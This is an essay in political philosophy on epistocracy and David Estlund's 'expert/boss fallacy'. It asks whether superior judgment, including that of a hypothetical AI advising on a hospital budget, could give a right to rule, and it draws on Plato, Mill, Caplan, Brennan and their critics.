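# The expert/boss fallacy and the case for rule by superior AI judgment

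## The claim that whoever judges best should rule

Epistocracy is government in which political power, or a larger share of it, belongs to the people who know best what a society should do. The idea is old, though the name is recent. Few people dispute that some political decisions are better than others, or that some people are better at making them. Defenders of epistocracy conclude from these two points that the better judges should rule, or should at least have more say than everyone else.

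For most of its history the argument was about philosophers, graduates and civil servants, but its newest version is about artificial intelligence. In an AI epistocracy, an AI system would rule on the ground that it is more likely than any humans to decide correctly. A milder version, in which officials keep their posts and enact whatever the system recommends, needs no constitutional change.

### Plato's doctor and Mill's extra votes

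In Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates says that the troubles of cities will not end until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy. Plato reserves the word "philosopher" for someone who knows what justice and goodness are, whereas most people only recognise many things that look just or good, and change their minds about which. He argues that whoever guards a city's laws ought to be able to see, and that people without this knowledge are as good as blind, so the guardians should come from among those who have it. He does not think knowledge is quite enough, however, because the philosophers must also match their rivals in experience and be at least their equals in every virtue.

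Plato explains the low standing of philosophers with a story about a ship. The captain is bigger and stronger than his crew, but he is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and they insist that steering cannot be taught. They dismiss the one man aboard who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds as a useless stargazer. Plato thinks it would be absurd for this man to beg for the job. He holds that people who need governing should go to whoever knows how to govern, as a sick person goes to a doctor.

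Plato's *Statesman* gives the fullest version of the medical comparison. A visitor to Athens asks his young companion to imagine a public that has lost patience with its doctors, who cut and burn people and charge them for it. The public calls an assembly where anyone, whatever his trade, may speak about drugs and surgical instruments. The majority's conclusions are written on tablets, and from then on the sick must be treated according to them. The companion calls this "a most absurd state of things" (Harold Fowler's 1925 translation). Nobody decides medical treatment by vote, and decisions about war or taxes are surely no easier to get right.

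The dialogue's advice for actual cities is more cautious. Cities don't produce a ruler with the necessary knowledge the way a hive produces its leader, so the visitor settles for written laws and strict obedience to them as the next best thing. He also describes the tyrant as an impostor who overrides the law for the sake of what is "best", as a true expert would, but does so out of desire and ignorance. The visitor accepts that people doubt whether anyone could deserve unlimited power, though he expects them to welcome such a person if one really appeared.

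John Stuart Mill made a more modest proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but he feared the result. Most voters would then be manual labourers, and he expected a low standard of political intelligence and laws that served one class. He therefore proposed that everyone should have a voice, but that some people's should count for more than others'.

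Mill bases his argument on the difference between private and shared business. If a matter concerns only me, I may follow my own opinion, however much wiser my neighbour is. If it concerns us both and we disagree, one of us has to give way, and Mill thinks it the greater wrong for the person with better judgment to do so. The wiser person has what Mill calls "a claim to superior weight". National politics is also shared business, but nobody has to give way completely, because an election can count every opinion and give some more weight than others.

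Mill conceded that no one can tell which of two particular individuals is wiser, but he believed that large groups can be compared with fair accuracy. He would have preferred a national system of examinations. Without one, he proposed giving two or more votes to employers, foremen, bankers and merchants who had kept up their occupation for perhaps three years. Members of professions that require a serious examination or education for entry would get their extra votes immediately, and university graduates would also qualify. He offered little evidence for this ranking beyond remarking that an employer has to work with his head and a banker has complicated interests to manage. He rejected wealth itself as a qualification because it depends far more on accident than on merit, and he insisted on a voluntary examination through which the poorest citizen could earn the same extra votes.

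Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, argues against a long line of interpreters that Mill did not regard plural voting as a temporary aid on the way to equal suffrage. Mill's wording supports Miller, since he calls equal voting "in principle wrong" and says he would defend plural voting even if his best hopes for an equal suffrage came true.

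The two proposals differ most in how much power they give to the wise. Plato gives his philosophers all of it. Mill makes it an "absolute condition" that the holders of extra votes must never be able to outvote the rest of the community, and his reason is as much about knowledge as about fairness. People whom nobody can resist no longer need to persuade anyone, and they soon stop listening. He thinks it is healthiest for people to have enough power to prevail when reason is on their side, but not when it is against them. Mill's argument is therefore hard to use in support of making every recommendation of a wise adviser law.

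Capable AI has revived the claim because it seems to solve the problem of finding the wise, which stopped both men. Plato's expert never appeared, and Mill had to rely on job titles and degrees. But an AI system and a government department can answer the same hundred questions and have their answers scored, so it starts to look possible to measure which one judges better.

### Being right, being obeyed and having a right to be obeyed

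If a machine does score better than people, what does that entitle it to? The answer requires two terms that ordinary speech blurs. Authority is the moral power to place others under a duty to obey, and legitimacy is the moral permission to enforce decisions by coercion. The philosopher David Estlund defines them in much this way in *Democratic Authority* (2007), and adds that legitimacy depends on the process that produced the command. He distinguishes both from brute power, which he says people can use rightly or wrongly, as they can a knife.

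According to a 2014 post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, legitimacy might make it permissible for the government to tax you, while authority might make it impermissible for you to refuse to pay. One could exist without the other. For example, an army that occupies a town and keeps the peace by decent rules may be justified in enforcing a curfew, but a resident who breaks it to see her sister may do nothing wrong.

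Other writers define these terms differently, which causes much confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, last revised 2025) distinguishes three things that philosophers have meant by political authority: being justified in issuing and enforcing directives, having the power to impose duties, and having a full right to rule, which combines both with a claim that the subjects must respect. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Political Legitimacy*, reports a similar split over legitimacy, which John Rawls and some others tie to justified coercion and many others tie to justified authority. Using separate names for duty and force is useful when the ruler is a machine, because an argument that succeeds for one may fail for the other.

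Neither term means the same as being right, or as being obeyed. Three ordinary situations pull these apart.

A doctor tells her patient to stop smoking. She is right, and her judgment gives him a good reason to believe that cigarettes are harming him. He would be foolish to light another one, but he has no moral duty to obey her. She is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theoretical authority, someone whose judgment is a reason for belief, rather than a practical authority, whose directives are reasons for action.

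Philosophers call a state a de facto authority when it keeps order and is generally obeyed because enough people believe it has the right to command. A man in a reflective jacket who waves cars into a field on the day of a concert is in roughly the same position. Drivers obey him because they take him for a steward, and they would do so even if he had bought the jacket that morning and planned to collect ten pounds a car.

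A traffic engineer driving on a straight road with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour may know that 60 would be just as safe, and half the cars around her may be doing 65. If the legislature had the authority to set the limit, she still has a duty to keep to it, even though the limit is wrong and widely ignored. Her duty comes from the legislature's authority to issue the rule rather than from the rule's merits. In Estlund's own example, where the stakes are higher, a jailer is sure that a jury convicted an innocent man after a properly conducted trial. Even if the jailer is right, he still has a duty, at least within limits, not to unlock the cell.

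Any argument for epistocracy has to show how expertise like a doctor's could justify authority like a legislature's. Estlund denies that expertise alone can justify it, and calls the attempt the expert/boss fallacy. His fellow philosopher Jason Brennan replies that people have a right to competent government.

### Two ways of handing decisions to an AI

An AI could come to decide public policy through either of two arrangements, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

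An AI might hold power by law, under a statute that makes its output on some subject binding, much as an independent central bank's decision on interest rates takes effect without a vote in parliament. No official would need to approve the output, and one who ignored it would be breaking the law. Defenders of this arrangement have to show either that the AI itself has authority or that lawmakers can lend it some of theirs.

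The alternative is wholesale deference, in which a government enacts an AI's recommendations without judging them itself but keeps the formal power to refuse. The constitution still gives the decision to the minister or parliament, a human still signs every act, and a single vote could end the practice immediately. Wholesale deference goes well beyond taking advice, because a minister who takes advice still judges it. She reads each recommendation, compares it with what her own staff know, and sometimes rejects it.

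A patient whose local ward closes may find the two arrangements impossible to tell apart, but they differ in whether anyone has to defend the better judge's right to rule. Plato's kings and Mill's graduates would hold their power openly, and anyone could challenge their right to it. When officials defer to an AI on everything, nobody has to claim that the AI has a right to rule, because the officials already have that right. They can answer every complaint by pointing to their power to refuse the AI's recommendations, even though they never use it.

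### An invented case: the hospital budget

In a hypothetical country, taxes pay for hospitals and parliament votes the budget each year. The health ministry tests an AI system by asking it to predict the results of 100 changes in hospital spending, such as whether waiting times will fall or whether a new clinic will reduce emergency admissions. The system is right in 80 cases. The ministry's own analysts are right in 60 of another 100 comparable cases, so they make twice as many mistakes as the AI.

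Parliament is impressed and resolves to enact whatever the AI recommends on hospital spending. The AI first recommends closing a small maternity unit in a rural district and moving the money to stroke care in the cities. Parliament passes this without amendment. Mothers in the district now have a longer drive, those who pay taxes still have to pay them, and the police will remove anyone who occupies the unit to keep it open.

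This is wholesale deference, but the resolution doesn't change the law. Members still vote and may vote no, and the house could quickly withdraw the resolution. If parliament instead passed a statute under which the AI's budget took effect automatically, the same system with the same record would hold power by law.

A supporter of the resolution will probably defend it in one breath. The AI judges hospital policy better than the ministry does, so parliament should enact what it recommends, and the people of the district should accept the result. Several separate claims are packed into that, and someone who has to judge the arrangement would need to check them one at a time:

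1. Does a right to rule follow from the AI's better judgment alone?
2. Could everyone under the arrangement who holds a reasonable view, even a mistaken one, accept that the AI knows better?
3. If better judgment is not enough alone, does some further principle, such as a right to competent government, turn it into authority?
4. Do 80 correct predictions against 60 show that the AI judges hospital policy better, or something narrower?
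5. Which objections would remain even if the AI's judgment really were better?
6. When parliament enacts every recommendation, who is actually ruling?

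## Does knowing better give a right to rule?

The supporter of the hospital resolution is using an old pattern of argument. Estlund breaks it into three claims, which he calls tenets. With their conclusion, they run as follows:

1. *The truth tenet.* Political questions have better and worse answers, and a vote does not settle which are which.
2. *The knowledge tenet.* Some people, probably not many, can tell the better answers from the worse ones more reliably than others can.
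3. *The authority tenet.* Because these people know better, they should have authority over everyone else.
4. *Conclusion.* The people who know better should rule.

Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting one of the three tenets. Many democrats have rejected the truth tenet or the knowledge tenet. Estlund accepts both and rejects only the authority tenet, so he can admit that a panel of economists would govern better than the voters and still deny that it has a right to govern.

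### Why Estlund grants that some people know better

Some thinkers deny the truth tenet because they dislike where it seems to lead. The economist Kenneth Arrow, a founder of the mathematical theory of collective choice, rejected the idea of an objective social good apart from what individuals want. According to Estlund's *Making truth safe for democracy*, one of Arrow's reasons was that such an idea could justify "government by the elite, secular or religious". The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who comes from a very different tradition, also holds that the only standards above political discussion are those for how people should conduct it.

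Estlund thinks democrats should not answer the case for expert rule by denying that political questions have better or worse answers. People who campaign for civil rights laws usually believe that they are asking for something just, whatever the legislature has decided so far. The denial implies that they are confused about their own cause. It also makes it harder for democrats to explain why anyone should bother to vote. If all that matters is a fair procedure, parliament could toss a coin between two bills, since all citizens would be equally unable to change the result.

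The truth tenet is also more modest than it sounds. Someone who believes that sex discrimination is unjust already accepts, in Estlund's sense, that there is a truth about it. Even a philosopher who thinks that moral statements only express attitudes can accept this, as long as she believes some laws are just and others are not.

The knowledge tenet has had its own critics, and Estlund reads Socrates as one. Socrates thought that wise people would have a special claim to rule, but he didn't think anyone was wise enough to make it. Modern democrats are more likely to feel that the tenet insults human equality. Estlund replies that upbringing and education affect how well people judge political questions, and that people who judge them badly are owed as much respect as anyone else. The tenet requires only that some people judge better than others, not that experts be infallible or that everyone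 agree on who they are. Almost everyone already believes that some people judge much worse than others.

### The doctor and the Catholics

The remaining tenet is authority, which Plato supported with the example of a sick man who goes to a doctor. Estlund answers that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent rather than from her skill. If a man understands the risks of refusing gallbladder surgery and still refuses, the best surgeon in the country may not operate, even if she is right that he needs it, while a less skilled surgeon may operate if he has agreed. Most citizens have never agreed to be governed by anybody, so a government that bases its authority on the medical comparison lacks the consent that gives the doctor her right.

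The comparison is imperfect because the gallbladder belongs to the patient, who will bear most of the consequences of his refusal, while a hospital budget is what Mill called shared business. The country cannot have a separate budget for each person who objects. A defender of epistocracy could therefore accept that consent is essential in medicine but deny that it matters in the same way in politics.

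Estlund's other example is about public law, so it does not have this weakness. In the online magazine Cato Unbound in November 2006, he tried out the simplest principle linking expertise to authority, that whoever actually knows best what should be done may make and enforce laws. If that were so, we could find out whether Catholics have a right to rule by finding out whether Catholicism is true. And if Catholics were powerful enough to take over, only they would have to settle the question. Estlund thinks this cannot be right. He then replaces "Catholics" with "economists" and says the argument's form neither changes nor improves.

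An atheist considering this example has to suppose that Catholics are correct. Otherwise he may find it too easy, since he thinks they are mistaken and so have no expertise to offer. In his book, Estlund asks readers to imagine that their own religious view is false. If knowledge gives a right to rule, they must accept that believers in the true religion may govern them, even though they sincerely doubt that those believers know the truth. Most people would not accept this, including many who are confident that their own faith is the true one.

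Economists might object that they can produce data and a church cannot. The objection is stronger for the hospital AI, because it has a score. This is a fair objection, but it changes the principle from "people who know best may rule" to "people may rule if they can show others that they know best." The Catholic example defeats only the first principle. Whether a good score could persuade everyone whose objections ought to count is a separate question.

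### Caplan on bossy majorities

Estlund was arguing with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University whose essay had opened the Cato Unbound exchange. The essay was based on his forthcoming book, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Caplan compared the economic beliefs of the American public with those of professional economists. In one survey, 47 per cent of non-economists thought "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80 per cent of economists thought it was no reason at all. Caplan presumed the economists were right. He suggested that a council of economists might have the power to strike down laws as "uneconomical", and that graduates might get an extra vote, as they had in Britain until 1949.

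Estlund first questioned whether economists are better judges of policy. He argued that a proper exam for voters would have to ask when a country should risk its soldiers' lives abroad, or how much personal freedom it should give up to protect the traditional family. Economists would do well on the technical questions, but perhaps not on the whole exam. Caplan replied that economists still disagreed with the public after he adjusted his figures for income, race and sex. Estlund thought that people educated in economics might also differ from the public in other, unnoticed ways. But his main objection did not depend on whether economists are better judges. He said that his morally wise mother might outperform the economists, and that this would not entitle her to rule either.

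Caplan's best reply is in a 2006 post, *The Bossy Majority*. He points out that majorities very often want to boss people around, so a panel of economists that blocks a tariff stops the majority from bossing consumers. He also suggests that if it is arrogant to give people orders because you know better, it is more arrogant to give them orders when you don't.

In *On Bosses*, Estlund agrees that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. He does not deny that someone can be a legitimate boss, but he argues that "because I know best" is not a good enough answer to what makes someone one. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is still a lot more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

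Caplan is probably right about that, and Estlund agrees that numbers alone do little to justify an arrangement. But a better reason may not be good enough. If two strangers argue over which of them should drive off in your car, the better driver has a stronger case than the taller one, but you wouldn't give either of them your keys. Caplan needs to add that politics is different because someone has to decide. A country must have some hospital budget, and if no candidate has a perfect claim to set it, the one who knows most may look like the obvious choice.

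Caplan's other posts suggest that this is closer to what he believes. He would leave people free to ruin their own lives, even if he knew for certain what was best for them. He objects to majorities because they impose their mistakes on everyone, as when voters support price controls on petrol and everyone has to queue for it. So Caplan thinks that knowing better gives a right to command when somebody is going to be in command anyway, though not in every case.

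Knowledge is only one of the things that matter in choosing who should rule. Estlund points out that majority rule and unequal voting subject people to power in different ways. A voter who loses one decision under majority rule may win the next, whereas a voter without a degree in a country that gives graduates more voting power has less power by law on every question. Estlund thinks this permanent ranking needs a justification of its own, beyond whatever justifies majority rule. Caplan has shown that majority rule needs a justification, but it doesn't follow that expertise is enough to justify rule by experts.

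In *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (2006), Estlund says he has argued only that nobody may overrule a majority just because it is mistaken. He does not defend every majority decision, and says, for example, that a majority may not boil anyone in oil.

### Is it really a fallacy?

A fallacy is usually a mistake in reasoning, but the numbered argument contains no such mistake, because its conclusion follows if all three tenets are true. In conversation, people use a shorter argument that is faulty, "She knows best, so she should be in charge." Its conclusion does not follow because it leaves out the authority tenet.

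But people often leave out premises. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" assumes that you would rather stay dry, and nobody calls it a fallacy. An unstated premise is a problem when people would reject it if it were stated. In his Cato Unbound post, Estlund describes the problem as a missing premise and uses the Catholic example to show that the most obvious candidate is implausible. When he introduces the name "expert/boss fallacy" in his book, he admits that he has not yet shown it to be a fallacy. He leaves that to a later argument that a claim to expertise must be acceptable from a wide range of reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones.

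The word "fallacy" is therefore stronger than Estlund's argument supports. He has shown that expertise alone does not justify authority and that the simplest principle anyone might add is a bad one, but not that every such principle is bad. He even supplied one himself when he told Caplan that if the superior wisdom of economists were acceptable in this way, it would justify their rule, within limits.

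Some defenders of epistocracy agree that superior knowledge does not justify having any power over others. Brennan says so in a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, where he also agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone. He replaces the authority tenet, which holds that superior knowledge does justify power, with the claim that incompetence is a reason to deny people power, a claim that needs its own defence.

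One could also weaken the tenet. In Estlund's version in *Making truth safe for democracy*, political knowledge is only "a strong moral reason" for whoever has it to hold power. This is much harder to deny, because it would be odd if knowing what to do counted for nothing when a country chose its rulers. But other moral reasons can outweigh a strong one, so it follows at most that people who know better have a serious claim to power.

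The authority tenet may also fail for a reason unrelated to whether people accept the experts. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique in the journal *Res Publica*, observes that the available options may depend on who is choosing. The midwives in the rural district, for example, might agree to share shifts with a neighbouring hospital if elected politicians negotiated with them, but not if an AI did. Only parliament could then keep a smaller unit open. Even if the AI picks the best of its options and parliament misses the best of its own, parliament may still do better. In that case, the AI's superior judgment would not justify its authority even on the epistocrat's own terms, because it would not produce the better result.

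### The missing premise in the hospital case

Putting a machine in the expert's place leaves the form of the argument as it was. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, makes a similar move with an argument for replacing ordinary parliaments with legislatures that each deal with a single issue. He argues that if it worked, it could also support decision-making by advanced AI. The case for the hospital resolution can be written like this:

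1. Some ways of spending the hospital budget are better than others.
2. The AI can tell which ways are better more reliably than parliament or the ministry can.
3. *Missing premise:* if an adviser judges hospital spending more reliably than parliament does, parliament must enact what it recommends, and the public must obey.
4. Therefore parliament must enact the closure of the maternity unit, and the people of the district must accept it.

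The supporter's evidence, 80 correct predictions against 60, is relevant only to the second line, and it may not be enough to establish even that. According to *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025), the ruler in an AI epistocracy has to outdo humans "individually or collectively", but the ministry compared its system only with its own analysts. Even a perfect score would not supply the missing premise, because predicting waiting times correctly does not establish who has to obey whom.

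The missing premise also has to explain why members of parliament would do wrong by voting no, why a mother in the district has a duty to accept the longer drive, and why the police may carry her out of the unit if she refuses to leave. Her duty is a question of authority, and the use of the police is a question of legitimacy, so one principle may not cover both.

A supporter can avoid the problem by claiming only that parliament would be wise to follow the AI, and that the public should obey the budget because parliament passed it. She would then have to explain in what sense parliament is still deciding.

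### What the objection leaves open

Even if the objection shows that expertise cannot give the AI authority, it does not show that a majority of voters or members of parliament has any. The doctor example also raises a problem for democrats, because most people have not consented to democratic government either. Estlund knows this and offers a separate argument for democracy, which he summarises in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009). He proposes that an authority can bind people who never accepted it if it would have been wrong of them to refuse when asked. He thinks refusing a democratic system that tends to decide well would be wrong, partly because everyone with a reasonable view can see that it has this tendency. A critic can reject that argument and still agree with him about experts.

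Estlund's support for democracy also depends on how well it performs. He told Caplan that voters must collectively do better than a random device, and that if they did not, and his theory was correct, democracy would have no legitimacy or authority. He took no position on whether actual voters meet this low standard. Caplan's evidence about voters could therefore still count against democracy, even if it could never justify rule by economists.

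The objection does not justify ignoring good advice. If the AI makes half as many mistakes about hospitals as the ministry's analysts do, a minister who doesn't read its reports is failing the patients who depend on her. She owes it to them to read the reports seriously and to have a good reason whenever she departs from them, because they will live with the result of her decision.

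## Could everyone ruled accept that the AI knows better?

Estlund told Caplan that economists could be entitled to rule, within limits, if their claim to superior wisdom were acceptable in the right way. Supporters of the hospital AI may think it is likely to meet this condition, since its score looks easier to accept than a professor's word. Whether it does depends largely on what "acceptable" means and who has to accept the claim.

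### Whose doubts count

As the Catholic example suggested, an expert cannot justify her power over a man by pointing to knowledge he sincerely doubts she has. For Estlund, the obstacle is the man's doubt rather than his lack of consent.

The simplest way to protect this man would be to require that everybody actually accept the justification, but hardly any government could meet that standard, because hardly anything is believed by everyone. The requirement would also give a veto to people who don't deserve one. Someone who thinks his own race should rule the others will reject any argument that starts from equality, and Estlund sees no reason why his rejection should matter. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund gives milder examples, such as a man who objects to an arrangement because it doesn't make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies.

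Estlund therefore divides points of view into qualified and disqualified ones. His acceptability requirement is that a justification of political power must be acceptable from every qualified point of view. Objections that depend on a disqualified view don't count. He adapted the idea from John Rawls, who wrote of "reasonable" citizens, but chose "qualified" to avoid the everyday associations of "reasonable". A person might also reject an acceptable justification out of temper or habit, so a survey of how many patients trust the hospital AI could not show whether its claim meets the requirement.

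Some critics think that only a true view should defeat a justification. Estlund answers that even if the pope had "a pipeline to God's will", it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be mistaken, but not crazy or vicious.

The philosopher David Enoch complained that Estlund offers little positive argument for the requirement. Estlund concedes this in *Reply to Commentators* (2009) and says that his support for the requirement comes from toleration. He asks how some people may use the state to command reasonable and conscientious others who cannot, given their beliefs, accept any justification for it. A reader who thinks that only good results matter will probably be unmoved. But Mill, who cared a great deal about results, made a similar point about his proposal for extra votes. He said that the less educated voter must be able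 to understand the grounds for someone else's greater influence and see that they are just. Estlund is unsure whether Mill meant this as a moral condition or as practical advice.

The requirement applies most strictly to force. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), notes that Estlund discusses it mainly as a condition on coercion and says that a weaker version applies to authority. In the hospital case, sending the police to clear the maternity unit would therefore be harder to justify than the claim that the protesters have a duty to leave.

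### Why more education may not mean better judgment

An invidious comparison ranks some citizens above others as political judges in order to justify giving them more power. Estlund conjectures that no such comparison can meet the acceptability requirement. The hardest case for him is Mill's proposal to give educated citizens more votes, because almost everyone agrees that education helps people to think about politics. Estlund grants that no one could reasonably deny that a well-educated population tends to rule itself more wisely, other things being equal. But he argues that people could still reasonably deny that a country would be better ruled under Mill's proposal.

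His reason is the demographic objection, which holds that educated people may differ from others in ways that damage their judgment enough to cancel the benefit of their education. For example, the people who seek education might be more racist than average and remain so afterwards. In real countries, graduates have been disproportionately white, wealthy and male. Even if they all voted in good faith for the common good, they would know less about lives unlike their own. Literacy tests in the American South, which the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned, kept many poor black citizens from voting, and so excluded people who knew racial injustice at first hand.

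A supporter of Mill could try to repair the scheme by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the whole population in race, class and gender. A sceptic then asks about religion, and he corrects for that too. She next suspects that the sample still contains too many racists, which nobody could realistically test. Estlund calls such a suspected feature "latent". Finally, with no particular feature in mind, she worries that something harmful accompanies education unnoticed. Estlund calls this a "conjectural" feature. Estlund's example is that educated people might be more sexually frustrated than others, and might govern like puritans as a result.

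Estlund doesn't claim that any of this is true. Under the acceptability requirement, it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect it. To show that even conjectural doubts should count, he imagines a literacy test whose organisers correct the results for race, class and gender, then give double votes to the people in the corrected sample. He still finds the scheme objectionable, and he thinks the possibility of unknown distortions explains why. In his *Reply to Commentators* he admits, "My argument runs out at this point". Someone could object to the scheme for a different reason, such as that it insults the people who get fewer votes, and would then have little reason to let pure conjecture count.

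The general worry has better support. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons (2025) draws on work by the political theorists Ingham and Wiens to explain how knowledge and bias could go together. Learning about politics takes a lot of time and brings an individual voter almost no benefit. Research in political psychology suggests that the people who know the most tend to be strong partisans, who are more likely to interpret evidence in their own side's favour. An exam in political knowledge could therefore select people for bias as well as knowledge.

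In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Brennan defends epistocracy against two versions of the objection. The first is that unequal representation is unfair in itself. He replies that caring about fair procedures does not commit us to equal votes for everyone. The second is that epistocracy would help advantaged groups and harm disadvantaged ones. He argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid this problem completely, and that the case against the others relies on questionable empirical assumptions. He may be right that nobody has shown epistocracy would do this harm. But Estlund needs only the weaker claim that a reasonable person could expect epistocrats to judge badly, and people can reasonably hold questionable assumptions. To refute Estlund, a critic has to show that his standard for reasonable doubt is too low.

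### What juries have to do with democracy

Estlund thinks knowledge can be part of the case for a government even if no group of citizens may rule because it knows better. His model is the jury. A jailer must not free a convicted man he believes innocent, and the neighbours of an acquitted man must not punish him themselves, even if they are sure he is guilty. The verdict binds them because the court reached it through evidence, cross-examination and discussion among the jurors, which make trials reasonably good at telling the guilty from the innocent. Estlund thinks jailers and vigilantes would have little reason to respect verdicts chosen at random.

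He calls the political version of this view epistemic proceduralism. Democratic decisions bind people, within limits, because the procedure tends to decide well and people with any qualified point of view can recognise that it does. A mistaken law can still bind, just as a mistaken verdict can. Democracy has to do better than a random choice and better than any other generally acceptable procedure, but it does not have to be the most accurate procedure. On this view, an AI that always outperformed parliament would be like a brilliant detective who identifies the culprit more often than juries do but may not lock anyone up on her own authority.

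Estlund argues that authority can bind people who would be wrong to refuse it, and he calls this argument normative consent. He imagines a society without public criminal justice, where some people design a jury system and ask everyone to accept its authority. He thinks refusing would be wrong, and that nobody can escape a duty by wrongly refusing it. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objected that whatever makes refusal wrong might create the authority directly, with no need to mention consent. Estlund replied that Sreenivasan had not supplied this simpler theory. Normative consent concerns only the duty to obey, and does not make it permissible to use force.

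### The same doubts about voters

If a reasonable person can suspect Mill's graduates of sharing a hidden bias, she can suspect the majority of voters of sharing one too, so democracy has to pass the same test that the graduates failed. Two of Estlund's critics have proposed rules that would stop him from counting this suspicion against graduates but not against the majority.

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a coherence requirement. If you must choose between two arrangements, you may not reject one because of an objection unless you have reason to think the objection doesn't also apply to the other. A country has to give its citizens either equal or unequal votes. Someone who rejects extra votes for literate people because of an unknown bias could reject equal votes for the same reason, so her objection does not count. He adds that the traits that accompany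 education may be good. Some studies have found less racial prejudice among educated people, and where that is true, the demographic facts strengthen Mill's case.

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), proposes a viability constraint, under which an objection to one form of government is unsound if it would rule out every other plausible form. He then tries to show that the demographic objection rules out democracy. He first grants democrats the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each has a 52 per cent chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. With more than 2,633 voters, the majority is more reliable than a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time.

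Mulligan weighs this advantage against Caplan's evidence that people underrate the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and are too pessimistic about the economy. He also cites studies suggesting that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in the 2008 presidential election. He thinks one could reasonably conclude that such biases outweigh the benefit of having many voters, and points out that he has more evidence for this than Estlund has for his conjectures about the educated.

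Before either critic published his objection, Estlund had answered a similar one from the philosopher Yuval Eylon, who pointed out that a stable majority may be as biased as an educated minority. Estlund replied by returning to the difference between losing a vote and having fewer votes. If graduates get extra votes, everyone else can ask, "why them and not me?", and the answer must be a claim about graduates that no one with a qualified point of view can deny. A majority is only a group that happens to agree, so defenders of majority rule have to justify only the system.

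Mulligan objects that this treats democracy as the default, when anyone who thinks political power needs justifying should start from no government at all. That is a fair point about government in general, but Estlund can defend his default more narrowly. Mill's scheme, like equal voting, lets a majority of votes rule the minority, but it also ranks the voters. If nobody can justify the ranking, the obvious remedy is to drop it and keep majority rule.

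Mulligan's evidence about voters is harder to answer. Estlund expects discussion to make democracy modestly better than chance. He does not rely on Condorcet's theorem, because he thinks people with systematically bad beliefs can easily do worse than a coin flip. But voters' biases could defeat his own claim too, and when he considers whether reasonable people might doubt that democracy beats random selection over time, he answers, "I'm not sure". He notes that majorities have often joined forces with oppressed minorities, and that voters' idea of the common good predicts their votes much better than self-interest does. His theory also describes a democracy whose citizens care more about the common good than they do now. This concern would help against selfish majorities, but it would not correct the biases Caplan describes. For example, a voter who wrongly believes that imports make her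 country poorer may vote for tariffs because she wants to help her country.

Gibbons concludes from the symmetry instead that demographic doubts count against replacing whatever institutions a country already has, because nobody can be sure in advance which biases the newly powerful will bring. The doubts count against extra votes for the knowledgeable, and also against extra votes for the young, who have a greater stake in the future but may be less mature. In a country that was already an epistocracy, they would count against making it more democratic. Gibbons accepts that democracies in general have a good record, but replies that we can't infer from this how a particular group will handle a particular kind of decision. By the same reasoning, if an AI had set hospital budgets for 30 years, its supporters could use these doubts to oppose giving the job back to parliament.

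Estlund accepts part of the symmetry, since he says that neither equal voting nor departures from it can be defended by ranking the wisdom of voters. His critics have shown that he should go further and stop counting pure conjecture as grounds for a reasonable objection. A doubt that applies equally to every arrangement gives nobody a reason to prefer one of them. But doubts still matter if there is some evidence for them and they apply to one arrangement more than to the alternatives, as the doubts about Southern literacy tests did. This would make Estlund's standard for a reasonable objection stricter, as Mulligan recommends, but keep the acceptability requirement.

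Countries may also be able to benefit from expertise without ranking their voters. Landa and Pevnick (2019) reject the usual choice between democracy and epistocracy, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy produces a form of epistocratic rule that avoids both the demographic objection and the objection from disagreement. For example, voters can elect a candidate because she understands hospitals, without a law first declaring her wiser than they are.

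### Who is too unreasonable to count?

If the requirement needs a stricter standard, someone has to say which views meet it. Caplan raised this problem in Cato Unbound, where he called Estlund's position "very close to a circular defense of democracy". He regards the average American's views on economics as "at least moderately crazy and vicious". Unless popularity makes a view reasonable, he argued, many of the public's views are unreasonable and should not count against rule by economists. He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to be the boss.

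Estlund can deny the circularity, because popularity plays no part in his test. A racist doctrine is disqualified even if nine people in ten believe it, and a religion with a hundred members may be qualified. But he has no general account of which views qualify, and Enoch called his particular rulings "terribly ad hoc". Estlund answers that people can judge particular cases without a complete theory. Enoch himself says that it is bad to subject atheists to Catholic doctrine, though he has not first defined good and bad.

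That reply is sensible for clear cases, but Caplan's isn't one. A man who blames immigrants for a weak economy may have been misinformed, or he may just dislike foreigners, and his objection would count in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Even if he were disqualified, the economists would still have to satisfy everyone else before they could rule, including people who understand economics but doubt that it teaches anyone when to go to war.

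Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. The Nazis' objections don't count, so the requirement cannot prevent a few decent people from ruling on the ground that they know better. Estlund would probably not mind, since he doesn't want to defend a Nazi majority. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this would make Estlund "an epistocrat of a sort". That goes a little too far because, as Lippert-Rasmussen himself notes, meeting the requirement is necessary for authority but may not be sufficient. The example does show that the requirement can allow rule by a wise few in some societies.

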